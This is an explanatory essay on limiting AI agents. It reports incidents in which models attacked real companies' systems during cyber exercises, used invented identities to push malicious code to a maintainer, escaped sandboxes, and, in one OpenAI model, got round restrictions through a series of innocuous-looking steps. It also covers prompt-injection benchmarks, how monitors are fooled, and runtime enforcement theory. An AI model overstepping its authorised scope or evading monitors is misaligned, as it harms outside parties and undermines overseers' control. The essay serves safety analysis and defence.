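When the researchers interrupted the run to ask whether the company was real, the model said yes 89% of the time. It also said 75% of the time that it was authorised to access the system. When they asked who had granted that authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it was not authorised. When they reran key moments, the model questioned ownership or authorisation unprompted in its reasoning in only 1.5% of the reruns.

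The researchers used resampling to find out what the model's decision depended on. They cut the transcript at a chosen point, edited what the model had seen, and let the model continue from there many times.

| What the researchers added | Reruns in which the model engaged the real company's system |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A registration record showing an established business | 67% |
| A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly all of them only reading |
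| A note to the model that access was prohibited | 0% |

More proof that the company was real made no difference, because the model already accepted that. A statement about permission made a large difference, as it had for the coding agents that Qu and colleagues tested. One sentence about scope might well have prevented the most damaging of the three incidents Anthropic reported in July.

### From operational failure to biased reasoning

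In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" and wrote that the models had believed, arguably reasonably, that the real systems they encountered were simulations. In September it revised this view and attributed the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and to recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a narrow task. It also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said about them.

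Some trust in the prompt was reasonable, but there is a limit to how much contrary evidence it can outweigh. Suppose a model starts out 99% sure that it is in a simulation, and each result it sees is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulated one. After $n$ independent results, the odds that the internet is real are

$$\frac{1}{99} \times 2^n,$$

which is about 10 to 1 after only ten results. The run in which Mythos 5 published its package had nearly 1,900 actions. Real results are not independent, and a perfect replica of the internet would produce the same ones as the original. The research model settled on exactly that explanation. But a full replica of the internet would be an extraordinary thing to build for one exercise, so a careful reasoner would have given the idea very little weight to begin with.

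Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence when it saw it without the rest of the run. The researchers showed each result individually to separate instances of the model, which judged 79% of the results to be signs of real systems. During the run, the model had clearly labelled about 1% of them that way in its reasoning.

Resampling suggests that Mythos 5's stated belief did not drive its behaviour. At the point where the model committed to publishing the package, the researchers added signs that the network was real. The share of reruns in which it noted that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of reruns with or without the added signs. It stopped using that route only when told unambiguously that the host was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of reruns.

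The researchers also tried reminding Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. It stopped at once in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read. That fell to 55% when the model had taken one turn since the reminder, and to 40% after three turns. Without a reminder it never stopped. A sentence about scope at the top of the prompt may therefore be much less effective over a run of 1,900 actions than the experiments on Opus 4.7 suggest.

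These experiments have weaknesses. Each rerun starts from a transcript in which the tested model has already misbehaved. A second model often simulates the results of the tested model's later actions, and a third grades the outcome. Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions, such as the fall from 90% to 40%, more than any single rate.

In July, the company had taken some comfort that its most recent model, the research model, stopped by itself when it recognised a real company. When the researchers reran the episode from that point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each stretch of ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have had a 43% chance of stopping within a hundred actions. If it tended to repeat the same reasoning, it might never have stopped.

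The same model gave up readily when it had a proper way to do so. Its target had shut down automatically partway through the exercise, which made the task impossible. In another set of reruns, the researchers told the model it could end the task without penalty if its environment had failed. It then quit every time within four turns of discovering that the target was gone. The early version of Opus 4.6 had a command for quitting, but a configuration error kept it from working, and the model tried to abandon the task eight times before its budget ran out. For an agent with an impossible task, stopping and reporting is the equivalent of the car's full braking.

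The July account still explains how to prevent such incidents. Anthropic believes none of them would have happened if the exercises had been isolated as intended. The September revision concerns what the models did once the isolation failed. The evidence for the revision is strongest for Mythos 5 and weaker for Opus 4.7, which responded well to statements about permission.

### Repeating the behaviour in simulation

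Anthropic then built a simulated version of the problem, a capture-the-flag task that could be solved only by going outside the stated scope. It counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity, planting malicious software or breaking into an outsider's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

The two newer models improve on Mythos 5 but not on the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which scored 21% and 22% on the same test. These figures give little support to Anthropic's tentative suggestion in July that more advanced models might respond more appropriately. However, the company warns against using the test to rank its models precisely.

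Anthropic has a partial explanation for Mythos 5. It trained one version of the model on deliberately impossible tasks that rewarded it for accepting failure. Employees found a version trained without these tasks more usable, and Anthropic released that one, a choice it now considers a mistake.

The replication's results are hard to apply to real use. A second model ran each scenario and tried to draw out bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates. Nobody knows how often a deployed agent meets an impossible task with unclear authorisation. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about how far the results generalise. It is still worrying that a model would treat its own judgement that an environment is simulated as permission to act harmfully, because Mythos 5 wrongly made that judgement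 when it was on the real internet.

A related test gave models ordinary software and data tasks that they could not complete without probing or crossing a simulated sandbox boundary. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. The tendency therefore also appears outside hacking exercises.

METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents independently, with access to Anthropic's transcripts and staff. Its October paper, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), is separate from that investigation and relied only on the company's internal report from August.

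### A test with intended internet access

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests the capabilities of leading models, had a similar incident, although it knew its agents could reach the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute gave them access so that they could download tools, and turned off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. It ran seven models on simulated networks 122 times in July 2026. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations.

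AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. A person spotted the code and refused it. AISI found no resulting harm, but says the margin in several cases was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

Here the operators were right about the internet connection but had failed to limit what the agents could do with it. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because this had seemed unnecessary for models with safety training. It also had not told them that the internet was unavailable, so a false statement of that kind cannot explain their conduct. This counts in favour of Anthropic's September account, but not conclusively, because AISI can't determine when the agents understood that their actions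 were real.

Some of the exercises also contained contradictory limits. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that some prompts put the network needed for the intended solution off limits. In control terms, no sequence of actions could reach the goal and stay within the safe set. Mythos 5 received such a prompt in ten runs, and in seven it tried to attack the forbidden route rather than give up the goal. But AISI notes that agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

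Anthropic and AISI each published a further analysis in October. According to XenoSpectrum, both found that newer models showed far less of this behaviour. Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed to the drop, but AISI can't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised a test. If that is the reason, the improvement might not carry over to real work.

### Checking that a limit is in force

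Anthropic concedes that it had relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the environment. It now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify that configuration before each evaluation. By default, the environment's only outside connection should be to the model.

A tester has to run the check from the agent's starting point and from every machine the agent can take over, because $R$ includes everything it can reach through those machines. In the research model's exercise, the route to the internet ran through the machines the model was supposed to attack, so a tester who tried to reach the internet only from the agent's starting point could have missed it.

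Anthropic also wants testers to have the model itself test the sandbox. The model first examines the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses and then tries to get out, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise the test closely and run it without an internet connection, ideally inside a second sandbox. If the model fails to escape, testers learn only that this model did not find a way out in the time it had, which is why Anthropic recommends testing at length when an evaluation will run hundreds or thousands of times.

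Testers should also confirm that the exercise has a solution and state the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries in every prompt. AISI is adding its own checks that tasks are correctly specified and solvable. It will also require a reason for granting internet access, which its cyber tests used to allow by default.

A check before the run can't detect a change during it, so both organisations are adding live monitoring. Anthropic's new classifier looks for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. When it finds either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Previously, everyone had assumed what access a run had without measuring it. AISI's experience suggests that live monitoring could save days. Its general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on July 28, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour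 of the alert.

Monitors that judge the agent's conduct are less dependable. In July, Anthropic said the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour. It tested them on the three main incidents and found that its cyberattack filters would have stopped all three. Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's, possibly because auto mode's instructions exempt intended capture-the-flag activity.

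Another monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it too accepted the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated. Without those statements, it flagged about 50%. This result is a good reason to withhold the agent's explanations from the reviewer, as auto mode does.

Anthropic found faults like those in Irregular's exercises when it examined its own recent internal tests. Models had made use of several misconfigured sandboxes, though no outside systems were compromised. Even a correctly configured sandbox can have a flaw that nobody knows about, as OpenAI learned when its agents escaped a sealed test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines that attack. Anthropic has since moved its high-risk internal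 cyber tests to stronger isolation, and it has unreleased models try to break out so that engineers can fix the weaknesses they find.

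## Permitted steps that add up to harm

Even a well-chosen, fully enforced limit can let harm through, because most limits judge one tool call at a time. Suppose a company's purchasing agent may read the company's files and email its suppliers, both of which its job requires. One file states the highest price the company will pay for steel. An email sent before the agent reads that file can't reveal the price. Once the agent has read it, the price is in its prompt, and the agent could reveal it to a supplier through carelessness or because of a planted instruction. Software that searches outgoing emails for the figure would miss a hint such as "we have a little more room than that".

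An allowlist keeps an agent within a set of safe states only if every action on the list is safe in all of those states. Sending an email is unsafe whenever the prompt contains a secret, so a fixed list would have to leave out either reading secrets or sending email. A rule based on what the agent has already done can allow both.

### A rule with two states

In 2000 the computer scientist Fred Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, drew such a rule as a small machine that changes state as a program runs. For the purchasing agent, the machine looks like this:

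| Current state | Agent reads a confidential file | Agent sends a message | Agent does anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing confidential read (start) | Allow, and move to the state below | Allow | Allow |
| Something confidential read | Allow | Refuse | Allow |

The harness allows the morning email followed by the afternoon reading, but it refuses the email if the reading comes first. The agent can never send a message after reading a confidential file, so the set of histories without such a message is forward invariant. To enforce this, the harness only has to store one bit, which records whether the agent has read a confidential file.

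The rule also blocks a lot of useful work. Once the agent has read the price limit, it can't send the supplier a delivery address or ask the colleague who set the limit whether it is still current. It also can't run a web search if a search counts as sending a message. The rule would restrict coding agents more, because they read before they do almost anything else. If the company's source code is confidential, an agent could fix the tests in auth.ts but not push the fix to the server. Starting a new run clears the prompt and resets the machine, but this is safe only if the agent hasn't saved notes that it will read again.

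Schneider warns that a rule against sending messages after reading confidential data does what its author intends only if the author has identified every way of sending a message, including any "buried deep within the bowels of the target". In a command shell, any program that uses the network might send one. It would be safer for the harness to close the sandbox's network connection after the first confidential read than to try to recognise each message.

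*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tested five general rules of this kind on recorded runs. Each rule requires an approval at some point in the run before a certain kind of risky action, such as deleting data, paying money or sending information out. The rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks in recordings from AgentDojo, the benchmark used to test Progent, and 71.8% of the 483 attacks in STAC, a benchmark of attacks built from calls that look harmless individually. But they also flagged 36 of 123 harmless AgentDojo runs (29.3%), and 79.2% of the harmless banking runs, where paying money is often the task.

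Those false alarms are weaker evidence against rules over sequences than they seem. The AgentDojo recordings contain no approvals, so the rules treated every risky action as a violation. Kekatos and colleagues point out that a list of keywords would have given the same verdicts. How well a rule about past events works depends on how well those events are recorded, and a deployed harness could record approvals when users give them.

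The record also has to be trustworthy. A more precise rule might allow a payment only if the payee's details came from an earlier lookup. When the researchers tested a simple version of this check, planted text could defeat it in 94 to 99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Tying each value to the specific lookup that should have supplied it fixed this without adding false alarms.

### Narrower rules over sequences

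A rule can block less if it specifies which actions may follow a read instead of forbidding them all. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Google that writes such a rule for each request. Suppose a user asks an agent to refund whoever sent them money last week. The agent must first list the transactions, and may then pay only a sender and an amount that appear in the list. Progent adapts to new information by having a model rewrite its rules during the run. Sapien can instead specify, before the agent reads anything, how the permitted actions depend on later results.

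A policy could let the purchasing agent send one email after opening the file, but only to the supplier named in the request. The agent could then send the delivery address, but it could also reveal the price to that supplier. Sapien can add a check in which a language model answers a narrow question, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document. The model may answer wrongly, but a wrong yes can't allow anything that the rest of the policy forbids.

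To test the policies, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker had full control of the agent, and looked for any permitted sequence of steps that achieved the attacker's goal. Sapien's policies ruled out 93 to 95% of the attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark, compared with 83 to 87% for a list of permitted tools. With Sapien's policies, the agent completed one to five fewer of the 97 user tasks than it did without a policy.

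The second benchmark, Toolathlon, has much longer tasks, and the researchers designed its attacks to use the same tools and data as the user's task. In one, the agent is compiling interview feedback and the attacker wants it to turn a candidate's rejection into a strong recommendation to hire. On the full benchmark, Sapien ruled out 64.6% of the attacks, compared with 32.4% for the tool list, but about a third remained possible. The researchers write that generally no policy admits only appropriate runs, because whether a run is appropriate can depend on what a text means.

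Fixed rules about the sequence of an agent's actions work best where every request falls under the same procedure. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), Kamath, Zhang and colleagues enforced the rules of a simulated retailer and airline, such as identifying a customer before opening their order. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the agent, compliance rose from 77.4% to 100%, and the share of tasks completed within the rules rose from 71.8% to 75.2%. Compliance reached 100% because the software refuses any call that would break a rule, so the figure does not show that the rules were the right ones. *MENTOR* (2026) also enforces rules about the sequence of calls, but it uses a language model to label tool outputs written in ordinary language, so rules that use those labels can fail when a label is wrong.

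### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider's paper is best known for a theorem about the limits of all such mechanisms. His monitor observes each step just before a program takes it, records the earlier steps, and can stop the program. It has no information about what the program will do later or what it would have done in other circumstances.

A monitor that can only stop a run must have grounds for doing so in the run's history. The history must already break the policy, and no later step may be able to repair it. Every forbidden run must also reach such a point after finitely many steps, or the monitor would never act. Write $\sigma$ for a run, $\sigma[..i]$ for its first $i$ steps, and $p$ for the test that an acceptable run passes. An enforceable policy has to satisfy

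$$\neg p(\sigma) \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i \;\, \forall \tau : \neg p\big(\sigma[..i]\,\tau\big),$$

where $\tau$ is any continuation. In words, every forbidden run has a beginning that nothing afterwards can put right. Computer scientists call policies of this form safety properties. Schneider proves that no monitor of this kind can enforce a policy that is not one.

"Send nothing after reading a confidential file" meets the condition, because no later step can undo the sending. Basin et al. (2012) likewise count access rules that depend on history among the enforceable policies. "Every customer who pays gets served" does not meet it. However long a customer has waited, the next step might serve them, so there is never a point at which the monitor should stop the run, and stopping it would not serve the customer. For the same reason, Sapien cannot help if planted text causes an agent to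 abandon its task.

A monitor that works by stopping the program can enforce only safety properties, and not all of them. A rule that nobody may wait more than ten seconds is a safety property, but stopping the program can't enforce it because time keeps passing.

Stopping an agent can also do damage. An agent halted halfway through moving a database may leave customers' records split between two systems. *More Enforceable Security Policies* extends Schneider's analysis to monitors that can insert or suppress actions while the program continues. Such a monitor might finish or reverse the move if someone has worked out how, just as a control engineer would plan a fallback manoeuvre.

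### Why information flow is different

The standard exception to monitoring is information flow, meaning what an outsider can infer from observed behaviour. Whether a message reveals a secret depends partly on what the sender would have written if the secret had been different.

Suppose the confidential file says either that the company will accept a higher price or that it won't. A supplier asks whether the company can meet on Tuesday, and two agents handle the request differently:

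| Agent | Reply if the file says a higher price is acceptable | Reply if the file says it is not |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No |
| B | Yes | Yes |

A supplier who knows A's habits learns the company's position from its reply, while B's reply reveals nothing. But when the file lists a higher price as acceptable, both agents read the same words and send the same reply, so their runs are identical. A monitor sees only the run, so if it allows B's reply, it must also allow A's.

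*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) later gave a general account of policies about sets of runs rather than single runs, with secure information flow as a leading example. Schneider notes that monitors said to prevent information flow actually enforce a stricter policy that is sufficient to prevent it. The two-state machine enforces such a policy. If its author has identified every way of sending, it stops A from leaking the company's position in a message, but it also stops B from arranging a meeting.

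Some of the lost work is therefore unavoidable. A better rule could allow more harmless messages than the two-state machine does, but any monitor that guarantees secrecy has to block some messages that reveal nothing. A harness could get more information by running the agent again with a different file and comparing the replies, but that goes beyond monitoring a single run. A language model's wording also varies from run to run, so one comparison would reveal little about whether the file affected the reply.

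### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a case in which checks on single actions were not enough. The company had given some of its staff access to a model built to work alone for very long periods, which had also disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. While staff were using it, the model sometimes got round restrictions that blocked its goal, including through a series of steps that each looked acceptable. OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed this behaviour, and the company paused access.

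OpenAI concluded that safeguards for long runs must check whether each action is allowed and also address the question "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?" Before restoring limited access, it added a monitor that reviews the whole run as it develops, looking for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

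The reviewers in Claude Code and Codex also receive some of a run's history, but they use it to judge the next action. OpenAI's monitor can act on a pattern even when no single step deserves refusal. It is also meant to predict the outcome a run is "working toward", which Schneider's monitor can't do. Those predictions can be wrong, so the monitor will sometimes interrupt good work or miss bad work.

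OpenAI tested the changes by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low-severity, but it published no rates. The replays are weak evidence about behaviour that nobody has encountered yet, because they came from the kind of incident that had prompted the safeguards. OpenAI also reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it had restored access, which is more informative but covers a short period.

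OpenAI made other changes besides the monitor. It had found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so it trained the model to retain them. It also turned the incidents into new tests and made long sessions easier for users to inspect. Any of these changes could account for part of the improvement.

*How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the layers of internal monitoring that OpenAI had in place by October. Probes of the model's internal activity come first, followed by a reviewer model, an investigating agent, an automated investigation and a human response.

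A monitor also needs a way to stop what it detects. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and that also halts the output if the system itself fails. An agent can still send many emails in 35 seconds. Such a system limits how long a harmful run can continue, but it doesn't provide Schneider's guarantee, which requires a check before every step.

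### Learning the region from outcomes

If nobody can write a rule that separates good sequences of steps from bad ones, software might learn the difference from examples. Several research groups have tried to train software to learn the kind of safe region that control engineers normally derive from physics.

An early attempt, Miyaoka and Inoue (2024), in *CBF-LLM*, applied a barrier function to ordinary text generation. The state is the text written so far. The barrier function $h$ comes from an existing model that classifies the sentiment of a text, and is the text's positive score minus the larger of its neutral and negative scores. Each time the language model is about to add a token (a word or part of a word), the filter allows only tokens for which

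$$h(x_{\text{next}}) \ge (1 - \alpha)\,h(x),$$

where $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\alpha = 1$ the filter merely requires the text to stay positive. Smaller values also limit how quickly the score may fall, like the barrier condition for the car.

Miyaoka and Inoue generated 100 samples from a single opening, which told someone that they would be a good researcher in the future and broke off at "but". The classifier's score stayed positive for all the filtered texts. The filter rejected about 138 tokens per text with $\alpha = 0.8$ and about 162 with $\alpha = 0.3$, compared with 210 for the simple version. The experiment showed that the mathematics can be applied to text and that gentle early corrections can reduce the number of interventions. It also showed that the guarantee means little if the classifier is poor, since one text that passed the simple version continued,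 "The world is too great and your work is too tiny."

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, took their failure labels from consequences instead of wording. Their guardrail, ReGuard, works from an encoding of the text the agent has received and the actions it has taken. During training, a simulator reports how close each situation is to failure, for example the distance to the nearest obstacle or the amount by which a shopping cart is under budget. The guardrail learns to estimate

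$$V(z) = \max_{\pi} \, \min_{t \ge 0} \, \ell(s_t),$$

where $z$ is the encoded history, $\ell(s_t)$ is the distance from failure at time $t$, and $\pi$ is any way of acting from now on. $V$ is therefore the smallest margin the agent will have if it does its best to stay safe. If $V$ is negative, failure is already unavoidable. The same training produces a recovery policy, which takes over when the agent's proposed action would make $V$ negative.

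Their shopping test illustrates why this is better than checking each step. An agent has to bring a cart of seven items, worth $469.89, under a budget of $50 before checkout, and may remove only five items. In the run they show, an unprotected Llama model removed items in this order:

| Item removed | Cart total | Lowest total it could still reach |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | $469.89 | $31.46 |
| $68.50 | $401.39 | $31.46 |
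| $23.95 | $377.44 | $31.46 |
| $14.47 | $362.97 | $50.99 |
| $34.00 | $328.97 | $118.98 |
| $209.99 | $118.98 | $118.98 |

Every removal reduced the total, so a rule allowing any step that brought the cart closer to the budget would have permitted all five. But after the third removal, the agent could no longer meet the budget and would miss it by at least 99 cents, like the car that has not hit the wall but can no longer stop. ReGuard removed the four most expensive items and the cheapest one, and finished at $40.94.

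This test had only eight starting carts, and ReGuard succeeded with seven of them. So did GPT-4o, which had no special training for the task, while the smaller Llama models succeeded with four or five. In a harder test, the guardrail steered a simulated car past obstacles using only a written description of the scene. It reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. A version with direct access to the car's true position reached the goal safely in 85.2% and failed in 13.2%. GPT-5, prompted to act as a guardrail with minimal reasoning, succeeded in 39.5%.

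ReGuard's weak point was predicting whether its recovery policy would work. It identified only 56% of the actions from which that policy would have failed, and missing such an action means intervening too late to recover.

In a third domain, the guardrail advised a simulated driver, played by another language model. With advice, the failure rate fell from 54.7% to 25.4%. When the driver acted only on advice that seemed urgent, the rate fell from 67.8% to 57.1%. The researchers put the correct steering action in the guardrail's prompt, so this tested how well it could persuade the driver, not whether it could work out what to do.

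### Steering the model's internal state

In February, *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) introduced BarrierSteer, which moves the safe region inside the language model. Its state is the model's hidden state, a long list of numbers the model computes at an intermediate layer as it writes each token. Neural networks learn barrier functions that separate the hidden states of safe responses from those of unsafe ones. If the current state falls on the unsafe side, the system changes the numbers just enough to satisfy a barrier condition, and the model continues from there.

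People or automatic classifiers label each response as a whole, so every token in an unsafe response counts as an unsafe example, including harmless opening words. This means no one has to mark where a response became dangerous, but many labels in the training data are doubtful.

Tran and colleagues tested four models of modest size on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, using 320 kinds of harmful behaviour for training and 80 others for evaluation. BarrierSteer reduced the average success rate of nine known attack methods from between 6% and 51%, depending on the model, to between 0 and 1.3%. Attacks that adapted to the defended model succeeded more often, between 1.6% and 53% of the time, compared with 62% to 74% without the defence.

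Stronger steering helps against adaptive attacks but makes the model less useful. On the smallest model, the strongest setting cut the attacks' success rate to 2.7%, but the model refused 77% of the harmless requests in a test of excessive caution, up from 28%. Even at the recommended setting, this model's score on a mathematics test fell from 24.9% to 13.0%, although the other three models' scores fell only slightly.

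In these tests, BarrierSteer and CBF-LLM kept generated text within the region a classifier accepts, but neither controlled an agent that used tools. Accepted text, such as "Yes, Tuesday suits us", can still be part of a harmful sequence.

### What the labels decide

A learned guardrail still needs a specification. In the shopping test, a person chose the $50 budget, and the guardrail had to learn only which carts could still meet it, which anyone can check with arithmetic. In BarrierSteer, the labels define what "unsafe" means, so the learned boundary reflects whatever the labellers overlooked or disagreed about.

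Labelling helps because people can often recognise harm in a finished run that they could not have described beforehand. The boundary learned from these labels can also extend to cases that people did not label. Tran and colleagues trained separate barriers for 14 categories of risk, and a barrier trained on only one category reduced harmful responses across all 14 from 22.8% to 4.7% on average.

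A learned filter can also generalize wrongly from its training runs. If agents in those runs had submitted hundreds of web forms without causing trouble, the filter might well have treated the form for homicide tips as safe, even though the labellers had made no mistake about any run they saw. For the purchasing agent, somebody would have to decide which past emails leaked the company's position, and sensible people could disagree about whether "we have a little more room than that" did.

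Training on consequences, as ReGuard does, avoids some of these judgements but needs an accurate simulator, and Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that building one is still an open problem in many domains. A simulator for a shopping cart only has to add prices, but one for the purchasing agent would have to predict what a supplier infers from an email. Their guardrails also depend on a fixed definition of failure, while users of an open-ended agent need a new definition for almost every task.

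### What survives an error

Like any safe set, a learned region prevents failure only if it contains no failure states and always leaves the system an action that keeps it inside. CBF-LLM's region contained a failure, if its discouraging sentence counts as one. When ReGuard is overconfident, it accepts actions from which its recovery policy will fail, which can leave the system with no way to stay inside. If the learned region leaves out some safe states, the immediate result is lost work, but the omission can also remove the system's only way back to safety.

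Tran and colleagues guarantee that steering keeps the hidden state in the learned region locally, under an approximation of how that state changes over one step. They state that this protects users only if the learned barriers capture the intended property. If the labels are wrong, the proof is still valid but applies to the wrong region.

An engineer could recover a stronger guarantee with a bound on the error. If the learned function $\hat h$ never differs from a true barrier function $h$ by more than $\varepsilon$, then

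$$\hat h(x) \ge \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; h(x) \ge 0,$$

so a filter that can hold this extra margin keeps the system in the true safe set. Control engineers handle a sensor with a known maximum error in the same way. For text, nobody has such a bound. A test set gives an average error over the cases someone collected, while an attacker looks for the worst case, as the adaptive attacks on BarrierSteer did. Without the bound, what remains is an estimate of how often the filter will fail on runs like those in the test. If the agent also runs in a sandbox, the sandbox's limits still hold when the filter is wrong.

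## Can a list of limits be complete?

A list of limits is complete if an agent that keeps to it cannot cause serious harm. Completeness alone is as easy to achieve as it is for the robot that never moves. A sceptic therefore has to show that no complete list leaves an open-ended agent enough room to work. The argument goes like this:

1. Whether an action does harm can depend on facts that the list's author does not know beforehand and that software cannot look up during the run.
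2. Open-ended tasks regularly call for such actions.
3. If the list permits one of these actions, the agent may do harm with it. If the list forbids it, the agent can't do its job on the occasions when the action would have been harmless.
4. Therefore, any list written in advance either lets some harm through or makes the agent much less useful.

The words about software matter because the author does not need to know whether a repository is public if the harness can check before each push. The conclusion follows from the premises, so the dispute is about whether the first two are true. That depends heavily on where the agent works.

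### Five premises in three settings

We can see which of control theory's five premises hold for a language agent by looking at a coding agent in three settings. In a sealed folder, it works on a copy of a project while the owner keeps the original elsewhere, and its sandbox has no network connection or credentials. On a company network, it uses an employee's account to reach shared files, databases and internal messages. On the open web, it can visit any site and fill in any form.

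| Premise | Sealed folder | Company network | Open web |
|---|---|---|---|
| The designer knows the relevant variables | Yes: the files and running programs | Partly: an inventory lists systems, but not who relies on them | No |
| Harm is a function of those variables | Yes, until someone uses the agent's work | For some harms, such as an outage | For a few, such as money spent |
| The designer can bound how they change | Yes: nobody else changes them | Partly: locks and permissions restrain colleagues | No: strangers may respond in any way |
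| The harness can measure them | Yes | Mostly, for data; not for people's plans | Only what each site shows |
| A safe action always exists | Yes: stop and discard the copy | Usually, if the agent takes its steps in the right order | Usually before it submits something, not always afterwards |

The sealed folder passes because its designer has removed almost everything that could make it fail. On the company network, the hardest part is defining harm. Suppose an agent deletes two hundred customer records. If those customers had asked the company to erase their data, the agent did its job; otherwise, it did serious damage. The database looks the same in both cases, and software could check the deletions against a register of requests only if the company keeps one and somebody thought to connect it.

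Garg and colleagues make the premise about change exact. They assume that outside disturbances never push the state faster than some number $\gamma$. In the notation used for the car, the barrier condition then becomes

$$\sup_{u \in U} \Big[ \nabla h(x) \cdot \big( f(x) + g(x)u \big) \Big] \ge -\alpha(h(x)) + l\gamma,$$

where $l$ is a bound on the slope of $h$. As $\gamma$ grows, the controller has to push $h$ upwards harder, and eventually no available input is strong enough. In the sealed folder $\gamma$ is zero. On a company network, a lock on a database can keep other people's changes small while the agent works. But if an agent on the open web writes to a stranger, nothing bounds what the stranger does next.

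The folder's good rating also depends on someone having tested that it is sealed. The operators of the cybersecurity tests in which models broke into real companies also thought their environment was sealed.

So the sceptic's first premise is close to false for an agent confined to a sealed folder and plainly true for one on the open web. On a company network, it is true of some actions but not others, and much of the practical work of writing limits is identifying which.

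### Conditions that nobody can finish listing

Logic researchers met a version of this difficulty decades before language agents existed, when they tried to write programs that could reason from general statements such as "a rowboat can carry people across a river". In *Circumscription* (1980), the computer scientist John McCarthy pointed out that this statement holds only if the boat has unbroken oars and rowlocks that fit each other. However many conditions a programmer adds, somebody can think of another. McCarthy called this the qualification problem.

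A rule for an agent has the same problem. Deleting a temporary file is harmless unless another program is still using it, someone has saved the only copy of a report in it, or a court has ordered the company to keep it.

McCarthy's remedy, circumscription, is a formal way of jumping to a conclusion. The program assumes that the only obstacles to using the boat are those that follow from its facts. If those facts don't imply that an oar is missing, it infers that the boat can be used. McCarthy notes that this is safe in a puzzle, where by convention there are no unmentioned bridges or leaks. A person at a real river would treat the conclusion as a hypothesis. Anyone who lists an agent's known hazards and then lets it run is likewise conjecturing that the list is complete, and has to be ready to find that it isn't.

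McCarthy doubted that we could handle the unlisted conditions by assigning them a probability. People settle on the normal reading of a situation before they have considered leaks or sea monsters, so they have no list of possibilities to attach probabilities to. A reviewer model's measured miss rate has the same weakness, because it covers only the dangers that somebody put in the test set.

The qualification problem is much less serious for limits on where an agent's actions can have effects, such as those a sandbox imposes. These limits also depend on conditions, including a correct configuration and an operating system with no exploitable flaw, but the conditions are fewer, and engineers can test many of them.

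### What contracts leave out

Economists and lawyers have studied written instructions to human agents for much longer. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) draws on that work. The ideal is a complete contingent contract, which specifies the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. Real contracts fall far short of this. Even a specific promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves conditions unstated, since it probably isn't meant to apply if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

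Contracts have gaps for several reasons. People cannot think of every contingency, and drafting terms for the ones they do think of takes time and money. Some conditions are impossible to describe clearly or for a court to verify. Sometimes the parties leave a gap deliberately because they expect to know more later and would rather renegotiate or let a court decide.

Only some of these reasons apply fully to language agents. The work of drafting matters less to a company that will run the same agent a million times than to two people making one deal, and AI can help with it. But a harness, like a court, can't verify what a user meant, and drafters are no better than before at foreseeing what will happen.

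Human contracts are incomplete, but they work because law and custom fill the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use the example of a worker paid for each box she carries across a room. If a vase appears in her path, she walks round it, although her contract doesn't mention vases, because she knows she would lose money, her reputation or her peace of mind if she broke it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes knocks the vase over. They conjecture that any robust solution for AI will also need to draw on norms from outside the written objective.

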